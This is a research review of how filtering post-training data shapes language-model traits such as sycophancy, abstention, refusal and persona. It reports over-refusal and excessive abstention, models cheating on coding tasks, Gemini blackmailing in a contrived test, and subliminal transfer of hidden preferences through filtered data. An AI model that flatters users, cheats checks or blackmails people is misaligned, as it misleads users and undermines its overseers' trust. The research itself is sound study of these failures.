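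Filtering for correct answers does little to prevent flattery. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposed the right answer to a problem about greatest common divisors and the assistant praised the user before confirming it. Every answer was correct, so a filter that checked only the mathematics would have kept every conversation. When users later proposed wrong answers, the trained models confirmed them 67.1% of the time under the character prompts used in training and 46.1% under other prompts. Mentions of goblins, trained with the same kind of prompt, had hardly spread to other prompts, so some habits spread beyond their training context much more easily than others.

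Selecting answers with an ordinary reward model had a much milder effect on sycophancy in Africa and Mani's experiment. Training a model specifically to sound warmer is a stronger intervention and can also make the model less accurate.

### Narrower writing and shared vocabulary

Post-training can also make a model's writing less varied. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a model could continue a text at each step. In story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, where it reduced the branching factor by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

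Therefore, neither stage is always the main cause. The measurements also cover all the training in each stage, not just the filtering. They are still relevant to filtering because a model with fewer ways to continue a story tends to produce similar candidates, which makes it harder for best-of-k to remove a stock phrase.

Stock phrases can also reach later models through people. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed about 737,000 hours of conversation from podcasts, screened to exclude scripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a brief conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words, and the effect lasted through a distracting task.

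Yakura and colleagues didn't test whether later models learn from this speech. But if developers train on recent transcripts, removing everything a model wrote won't remove all of its vocabulary, because people will have said some of those words.

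## Effects on honesty

A model's honesty depends on at least three traits: making true claims, admitting when it doesn't know something, and keeping to a correct answer when the user disagrees. A model can have one without the others. It might correctly say that bleach and vinegar produce chlorine gas, then invent the ingredients of an obscure cleaning product, and then agree with a user who insists that mixing a little bleach and vinegar is safe. A filtering rule that improves one of these traits can harm another.

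### True answers that teach a model to make things up

Removing false answers from the training data doesn't guarantee a more truthful model. If an example states a fact the model never learned in pretraining, fine-tuning trains the model to assert something it has no basis for, and the model may start doing this on other subjects. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, cite several earlier studies that found this effect. They warn that quality filters can make it worse, because highly rated answers often contain expert detail.

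Their own filter, NOVA, favours examples that match what the model already knows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The filter uses the model's internal activations to measure how much these answers differ. Similar answers suggest that the model knows the subject.
3. A second model groups the answers by meaning. The filter finds the group that best matches the dataset's own answer and calculates what share of the answers it contains.
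4. The filter combines the two measures into a familiarity ranking, then averages this with a quality ranking from a reward model.

The quality ranking is necessary because selecting on familiarity alone reduced false claims but made the model worse at following instructions.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on different selections from Alpaca and had it write biographies. The table shows what percentage of the biographies' factual claims were accurate. With training on all of Alpaca, 42.4% were accurate.

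| Selection method | Top 5% of examples | Top 10% | Top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods that ignore familiarity | 47.9–48.2% | 43.2–45.8% | 42.2–44.3% |
| NOVA | 50.3% | 46.8% | 45.9% |

NOVA did best at every dataset size, but with 5% of the data the other methods achieved most of the same gain. Training on much less data may therefore have helped more than choosing familiar facts. Every model answered every biography prompt, so the improvement came from more accurate claims rather than refusals.

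Rejection sampling from the model's own answers should reduce this problem, since the model can only write facts it already associates with the question, though a lucky guess can still pass the filter.

### An early study of preference training

Training on answers that people prefer can also make a model less truthful. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) studied four older models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first fine-tuned each model on the answer people preferred in each pair, which amounts to best-of-2, and then applied either DPO or the RL algorithm PPO.

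| Trait | Average change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions | Fell by 25% | SFT |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | SFT |
| Leaks of private information | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Recognition of immoral actions | Improved by 31% | Both contributed |
| Toxicity | No clear change | – |

The rise in agreement with stereotypes may partly reflect sycophancy. The test measures whether the model agrees with biased statements, and Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpful answers made the models more inclined to agree with users in general.

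The researchers traced the changes back to the training data using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's results would change if one training example counted slightly more. The scores mostly matched their intuitions about which examples were harmful. In one example they linked to truthfulness, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the US, and neither the chosen nor the rejected answer names a candy.

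Li and colleagues suggest that developers could remove such examples. Goodfire later retrained Olmo 2 after removing examples, which is stronger evidence that data attribution can find a cause. Li and colleagues also didn't compare fine-tuning on chosen answers with fine-tuning on rejected ones, so the fall in truthfulness may come from the dataset as a whole rather than from the choice between answers.

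### Why a correctness filter removes "I don't know"

A correctness filter compares each answer with a reference answer. "I don't know" never matches the reference, so the filter discards it along with the wrong answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 30 are correct, 50 are wrong and 20 are "I don't know". A filter that keeps only correct answers leaves 30 examples, none of which is "I don't know". Questions that the model always gets wrong disappear, so the filtered data doesn't show how to respond when the model lacks the answer. A filter that removes only the wrong answers leaves 50 examples, 20 of which are "I don't know", so their share doubles to 40%. Reward models and judges that give confident answers higher scores would reduce that share.

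*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer factual questions. The table gives averages over four tests in which the models had no documents to consult.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: "I don't know" | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
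| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| RL rewarding only correct answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Rejection sampling, with some "I don't know" | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| SFT, with some "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| RL with a separate reward for "I don't know" | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

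After SFT on reference answers or RL that rewarded only correct answers, the models almost never answered "I don't know". RL raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but it also increased wrong answers by 9 to 10 points. A developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement from RL. SFT didn't raise accuracy, perhaps because the reference answers contained facts the models hadn't learned.

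In the rejection-sampling run, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question. If none was correct, they trained the model on an answer that ended in "I don't know"; otherwise, they used a correct one. This rule can count lucky guesses as knowledge. If a model guesses correctly only 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 samples is correct, and the model then trains on that guess. But the SFT run in the fifth row used the same rule and produced far more abstentions, so the rule alone can't explain why rejection sampling had so little effect on Llama.

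The last method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns 2p − 1 points on average, which beats "I don't know" only when p is above 50%. Developers can move this threshold by changing the penalty. A 3-point penalty raises it to 75%. A rejection-sampling filter could approximate the 50% threshold by keeping "I don't know" whenever fewer than half of the model's sampled answers to a question are correct.

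Like *TruthRL*, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards admissions of uncertainty, giving them the same full marks as correct answers. A model could earn a perfect score under this rule by never answering, but a penalty for moving away from the original model discourages this. The trained model mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. On the questions it still attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on a trivia test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on a science test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers to mathematics problems without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

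### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no answer because they leave out essential information or rest on a false assumption. No response to them can match a reference answer, so a correctness filter removes them from the data unless developers count "I don't know" as correct.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of rewarding models for admitting they don't know an answer. They trained four models with RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In some runs, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to these. OpenAI's o3-mini had made the unanswerable versions by changes such as deleting a key number. Every question included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

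The table shows how often the models said that unanswerable questions were unanswerable. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary RL, and the second is for RL with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Altered competition problems | Other mathematics problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
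| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

After ordinary RL, the models almost always invented an answer, even though the instructions gave them an alternative. Training on unanswerable problems largely fixed this in the three larger models but hardly changed the smallest. In the larger models, the improvement extended from mathematics to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?"

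The models lost at most 5 percentage points on four tests of answerable mathematics problems, and 3 to 10 points on a fifth test with only 40 problems. Some of this loss may come from faulty training data. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% weren't valid unanswerable questions. The training therefore probably rewarded the models for giving up on some problems they could have solved.

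### Abstaining too often

A model that says "I don't know" more often will usually say it to some questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests this trade-off in models that can consult retrieved documents. Two models fine-tuned with Trust-Align correctly abstained on about 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% and 57% before fine-tuning. But they attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones, while every other model and setting in the comparison attempted at least 79%. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge.

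Examples of "I don't know" also don't transfer well from one model to another. *KARL* (2026) points out that models know different things, so developers have to test each model and relabel the data for it. When a student model is trained on a stronger teacher's answers, the data includes confident answers to questions that only the teacher can answer, and a correctness filter will keep them.

Developers rarely publish enough for readers to judge how they handle this. Google DeepMind, for instance, does not report how much adding examples of hedging and refusal improved Gemma 4's factual accuracy, or how often the model now declines questions it could answer.

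### A feedback signal that rewarded agreement

Sycophancy can grow even when developers don't intend to encourage it, as it tended to in Africa and Mani's 602 runs. The best-known case, which involved a reward signal rather than a data filter, is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began withdrawing in April 2025, three days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

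OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

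A small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A best-of-k filter using the same combined score would then keep flattering answers instead of honest ones.

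Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, so this one had the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time and said it would add one.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

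### Training a model to sound warm

A filter that checks facts can miss a cause of dishonesty that lies in the style of the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

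The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models' in each case.

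| Addition to the question | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 points |
| User expresses deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

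Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused most of the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest one did worse on a general knowledge test.

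The researchers rewrote every answer, so a filter that slightly favours warm answers would probably have a smaller effect. They also found weaker and less consistent effects when they instructed the original models to be warm.

### Using other people's objections to choose answers

Personal advice has no reference answer, so developers can't filter it for correctness. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, instead had a model consider the other people whom a user's actions would affect. In one example, a busy researcher asks whether to have an AI write reviews of other people's papers. The method works as follows:

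1. An unchanging copy of the model lists the people affected, such as the papers' authors, and selects the three most relevant.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. Some take another person's point of view, because ordinary samples usually support the user.
3. The copy plays each of these people, as well as the user, and accepts or vetoes each answer.
4. In each preference pair, the chosen answer is one that everyone accepted and the rejected answer is one that somebody vetoed.

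The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs with a variant of DPO, repeating the process three times. They then measured how often the model endorsed users' actions, counting only answers that explicitly endorsed or criticised them. The counts below are approximate and come from a test with 1,000 requests for advice.

| Source of answers | Explicit endorsements | Explicit criticisms | Endorsement rate |
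|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 20 | 82.6% |
| Trained model | 137 | 145 | 48.6% |
| People | 190 | 193 | 49.6% |

The trained model's endorsement rate fell close to the human rate because criticism increased about sevenfold, even though explicit endorsements also became more common. On statements of intent to cause harm, where the target was zero, the endorsement rate fell from 52.3% to 2.8%.

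The model matched people closely partly because the researchers used separate prompts to choose settings that matched the human rate. In a run without a final corrective step, endorsement fell from 83% after the first round to 70% after the second and 45% after the third, so more training might well have made the model too critical.

The simulated objections seem to have been essential. When the model instead picked the answer it preferred from random pairs, without role-playing anyone, the trained model endorsed users 88.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% originally. The difference is within the margin of error, but self-grading didn't reduce sycophancy. The method can also fail because the simulated people reject every answer. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B and the original prompts, leaving no pairs to train on until the researchers adjusted the prompts and settings.

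Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used rejection sampling in testing, but not to select training data. Before scoring an answer, a judge checked that it responded to the user, since small models sometimes criticised the prompt's grammar or continued the text. If an answer failed, the researchers sampled another, and they dropped the prompt after five failures. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, the models needed few extra samples. On the other two datasets, models given only an instruction, such as to be critical, often failed the check. Dropping prompts can affect the measured endorsement rate, because the remaining prompts may differ from the dropped ones.

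Training a model to be neutral was a poor substitute. The model took no side in 96% of its answers to statements of harmful intent, but it often accepted the user's account and validated their feelings. When one user admitted cheating on a partner, the model said the user's feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating.

The main method also had side effects. The trained model more often blamed Reddit users whom other readers had judged not at fault. It sometimes replied as a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. It did this in 26.7% of its answers to statements of harmful intent, and a further round of preference training reduced the rate to 4.9%.

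## Why removing examples often fails to remove a trait

The obvious way to remove an unwanted trait from a model is to delete the training examples that show it and train again. Google DeepMind had good reason to expect this to work on the SFT data for its Gemini models.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training stopped after SFT on Gemini's data, before any RL or other later training. The researchers measured how often each version refused harmless prompts, complied with harmful ones, made the wrong choice in a dilemma or cheated when asked to make an algorithm run faster. They also had judges look for various behaviours in the versions' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model had very similar results throughout.

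The researchers conclude that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together, which makes SFT a promising place to intervene. They don't extend this to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's RL might be bad at teaching safety, or that the tests might miss what it does teach. Later stages do matter in some other models. For example, DPO reversed part of what SFT had done to Olmo 3's values.

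Even if SFT is where a trait enters, deleting examples from the SFT data may not remove it.

### Deleting the most suspicious examples

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested this on Olmo 3. Repeating its full SFT dozens of times would have cost too much, so they instead trained the pre-SFT 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its reasoning SFT data with the same mix of categories. They also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

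They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common after SFT:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

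For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers against a rubric.

The researchers tried several data attribution methods to find the training examples responsible for the behaviour. In one, they had Gemini 3 Flash rate how strongly each example might encourage the behaviour. In another, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects a behaviour from a model's internal activations. They also tried variants of Goodfire's activation method, and influence estimates like those Li and colleagues used. For each method, they retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of examples, then without the top 25%. As a control, they removed equal numbers of examples at random.

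Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted deletion clearly reduced. For the other six, it generally did no better than random deletion. The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks came from a training run that had gone badly, and the resulting model scored like the one before SFT on every behaviour.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because the phrase is rare in the data. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 of the 25,000, contain "valid" along with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Each method deleted 2,500 examples and could have removed all 50, yet the retrained models validated users' feelings as much as before.

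Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively more of the examples that the judge linked to presenting both sides. The behaviour became rarer, but deleting examples at random reduced it just as much. The loss of training data therefore seems to have mattered more than which examples they deleted.

When Rosser and Lee stripped the symbols that mark bold text from the training data and kept the words, the share of the model's answers containing bold text didn't fall. Bold should have been the easiest trait to remove, because a program can find those symbols. This result is less secure than the others, because a reader who made a quick attempt to repeat it, using Claude, found that stripping bold from the right examples helped. In that attempt, the model used bold in 69% of its answers before SFT, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the attempt might contain errors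 and that different test questions could explain the gap.

### Political leanings from coding problems

In another test, Rosser and Lee trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both still leaned liberal and presented both sides of questions, although coding problems rarely call for either. They used bold text and validated feelings less than a model trained on the full sample, and their refusals didn't increase at all.

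Refusals returned when the researchers supplemented the coding data with the examples most strongly linked to refusal. This is good evidence that refusal, unlike most of the other traits, depends on particular examples. It also fits with Goodfire's finding that removing preference pairs made Olmo 2 less compliant with harmful requests.

The other traits may have been present before SFT. Between pretraining and SFT, Olmo 3 goes through mid-training on about 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. This material includes the Tulu 3 collection, which the developers also drew on for their SFT data. Deleting an example from the SFT data can't undo what the model learned from similar text in mid-training.

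To check whether the behaviours came from earlier training, Rosser and Lee took answers from the published Olmo 3 SFT model, cut them off just before one of the behaviours appeared, and had the model from before SFT continue them. For most of the behaviours, the earlier model continued in much the same way. The exceptions were refusal and validation of feelings, which SFT seems to have taught. Yet deleting examples worked only for refusal. Earlier training therefore can't explain why it failed for validation of feelings.

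The researchers also repeated part of the experiment on a version of Olmo 3 that had not been through mid-training, which needed four times as much SFT to behave like an assistant. Deleting examples worked somewhat better on this version for the two behaviours they tested, especially for validation of feelings when they deleted 10% of the examples. Training on a single category of data also reproduced less of the assistant's usual behaviour. Mid-training therefore probably accounts for some of the difficulty of removing a trait, but the researchers still found deletion surprisingly ineffective.

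### Where deletion worked

The attribution methods might have been bad at finding the responsible examples. To test this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, so they knew which examples were responsible. They then used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete.

| How the researchers chose examples to delete | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
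|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence estimates | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found 97% of the risky examples, and deleting them eliminated the misaligned answers. Deleting the examples found by the probe worked nearly as well, even though the probe missed about a quarter of the risky ones. So at least two of the methods can identify harmful examples, and deleting those examples can remove a trait.

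The control was a much easier problem than the main experiment, though. All the harmful examples came from one source and gave bad advice on one subject, and the researchers deleted half of the dataset. In the main experiment, the traits had no known source, and the researchers deleted at most a quarter. The control shows that the methods can find blatant examples, but they might still miss subtle ones.

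A filter can also fail because it catches too few of the bad examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes a supervised fine-tuning experiment on a 32-billion-parameter coding agent whose training data contained examples of cheating. When the researchers deleted all of these examples, the trained agent cheated on less than about 5% of tasks. Deleting only a labelled fifth of them, as a developer with a weak detector might, did not get the rate that low.

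Sycophancy seems to be harder to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used Goodfire's method to look for the preference examples that made a model sycophantic. Deleting 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. If so, there is no small group of bad examples to find.

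### Limits of the Olmo experiment

The cut-down model gave usable answers to only 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the published SFT model and 14.5% for the model before SFT. Many of the behaviour scores may therefore reflect how consistently a model acted as an assistant. Rosser and Lee noticed that models with lower behaviour scores often gave fewer usable answers too. Full-scale SFT, with about a hundred times as many examples, might teach traits that the cut-down model never learned, and deleting examples might work better or worse on those traits.

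LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, could also have affected the result. It may be better suited to shifting a model's general manner than to teaching it many separate habits. If so, the model would learn traits together, and they would be harder to remove one at a time. Rosser and Lee didn't repeat the experiment with all the weights trainable, so we can't tell whether LoRA had this effect.

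A reader called the title of the researchers' post mildly misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the work provides no evidence about filtering pretraining data. Removing a subject before a model has learned anything about it is different from removing examples during supervised fine-tuning.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind's Engels and Nanda (2026), who also supervised Rosser and Lee's project, studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

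- Date confusion: Gemini expresses doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail: Gemini threatens someone in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
- Negative emotion: Gemini expresses distress when the user repeatedly says that it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers from Olmo's training data, which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another set, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

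Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it was trained on Olmo's. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. Across the three named teachers, the more often a teacher showed a trait, the more often its students tended to show it. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

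The researchers then looked for smaller groups of prompts that might be responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They trained Flash on four versions of the data for each trait and found the same pattern of results.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
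|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Largely absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

In the last two rows, the training data contains none of Gemini's answers to the selected prompts but keeps its answers to more than 90% of the original prompts. Replacing the selected answers removed the trait, but deleting the selected prompts had almost no effect.

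A likely reason is that deletion leaves the model with no example of what to do instead. Olmo's answers to questions involving dates show it a different response. Without them, the model has to generalise from the rest of Gemini's answers, which apparently favour the trait. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones probably reduced over-refusal for a similar reason.

Blackmail was also easy to introduce through prompts that had little to do with it. In one run, the researchers used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, and blackmail still increased. All 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo had refused each one. Engels and Nanda suspect that the cause is Gemini's general readiness to role-play, since the test resembles a story in which blackmail is the expected next step.

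A model can score low on blackmail because it doesn't notice the opportunity. The Olmo model almost never mentioned the opportunity in its reasoning, so its low score probably reflects limited ability. That doesn't explain the result for Flash. After training on Olmo's answers, Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than versions trained on other answers, but it was the least likely of them to act on it.

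### Five possible explanations

Engels and Nanda consider several reasons why a trait might survive filtering. The main ones are these:

- **Mild traces.** The remaining examples contain weak versions of the trait that the filter missed, and training on them produces stronger versions.
- **Subliminal learning.** The teacher's answers carry a statistical trace of the trait, even when their content has nothing to do with it.
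- **An inferred persona.** The data as a whole suggests a certain kind of assistant, and the model takes on that character's other traits too.
- **Underspecified prompts.** The SFT prompts don't cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
- **Pretraining.** The trait is already fixed before SFT, and any SFT data would bring it out.

Date confusion and blackmail largely disappeared when Flash was trained on Olmo's answers, so pretraining can't explain them alone. The experiments are also evidence against underspecified prompts as the cause, because the traits could appear without Gemini's own SFT prompts, and when only Olmo's prompts were used, the outcome depended on which model had answered them. Mild traces, subliminal learning and an inferred persona all remain possible explanations.

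For negative emotion, by contrast, the evidence suggests that the prompts mattered and the teacher had little effect. Pretraining may also have contributed, because Flash expressed more negative emotion than Olmo after training on the same Olmo data. The researchers didn't investigate whether Gemini's prompts leave the behaviour unspecified or include some that provoke frustrated answers.

Mild traces can't easily explain Rosser and Lee's coding experiment, because solutions to coding problems contain little political content, mild or strong. Their results fit better with the idea that the model had learned the traits before SFT and that any assistant-like data could bring them out. The explanation may therefore differ between traits, and even between models.

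### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, in which a preference for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure, which works as follows:

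1. Researchers give a model a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A filter deletes any continuation that refers to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control, which learned from lists written by a model with no owl prompt.

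The student names owls more often than the control does, although its training data contains no mention of animals.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model. The owl prompt slightly changes the teacher's internal calculations, which changes the numbers it writes. When the student learns to write the same numbers, the easiest adjustment is apparently a similar change to its own calculations, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a model with different weights, learning the same numbers needn't produce the same change.

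Blank and colleagues found direct evidence for this account. The system prompt had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. During training, the student learned a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's change along that direction, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Vectors from an Olmo model, by contrast, made number lists from a Qwen model harder to predict.

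*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced much of the effect to a small set of tokens, at positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Each of these tokens is an ordinary number, so a filter that reads the text is unlikely to find the signal.

Subliminal learning can occur without a shared starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on number lists and counted how often a student favoured the target animal more strongly than every control did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and pretraining data orders, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase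 of 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also cite research in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

Researchers disagree about how much LoRA contributes to subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. They also found that it was fragile. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did see the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

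These findings make subliminal learning an unlikely main cause of Gemini's traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and Flash also tended to follow Kimi and GLM, which come from other companies. Engels and Nanda treated this as evidence against subliminal learning. Later work by Tang and colleagues weakens their argument, since some transfer between different models is possible, but the transfer through number lists was usually small. The students also expressed date confusion less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' rates.

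### A character that fits all the data

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

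The idea explains, for example, why models trained to write insecure code can start expressing a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training favours a malicious character. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer has this effect, because writing it is then just following instructions.

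A simple calculation shows how a persona could survive deletion but not replacement. Suppose that before SFT, a character who doubts the date and one who doesn't are equally likely. The training data has 1,000 answers. Each of the 100 answers about dates is 1.1 times as likely to come from the doubting character, and each of the other 900 is 1.01 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives the odds in favour of the doubting character:

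- With all 1,000 answers, the odds are about 107 million to 1.
- After deleting the 100 answers about dates, they are about 7,700 to 1.
- After replacing those 100 with answers that point equally strongly the other way, they are about 0.6 to 1.

Deleting examples removes the strongest evidence for the doubting character, but the weak evidence in the other 900 answers is still overwhelming when combined. Replacing them also adds evidence against that character, enough to outweigh what remains.

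Real models don't perform this calculation exactly. When Gemini's answers gradually replaced Olmo's at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers. Under the exact calculation, it would have stayed almost absent and then appeared abruptly. The calculation would also give the same result if the weak evidence consisted of mild traces of the trait, so it doesn't favour the persona explanation. Engels and Nanda couldn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

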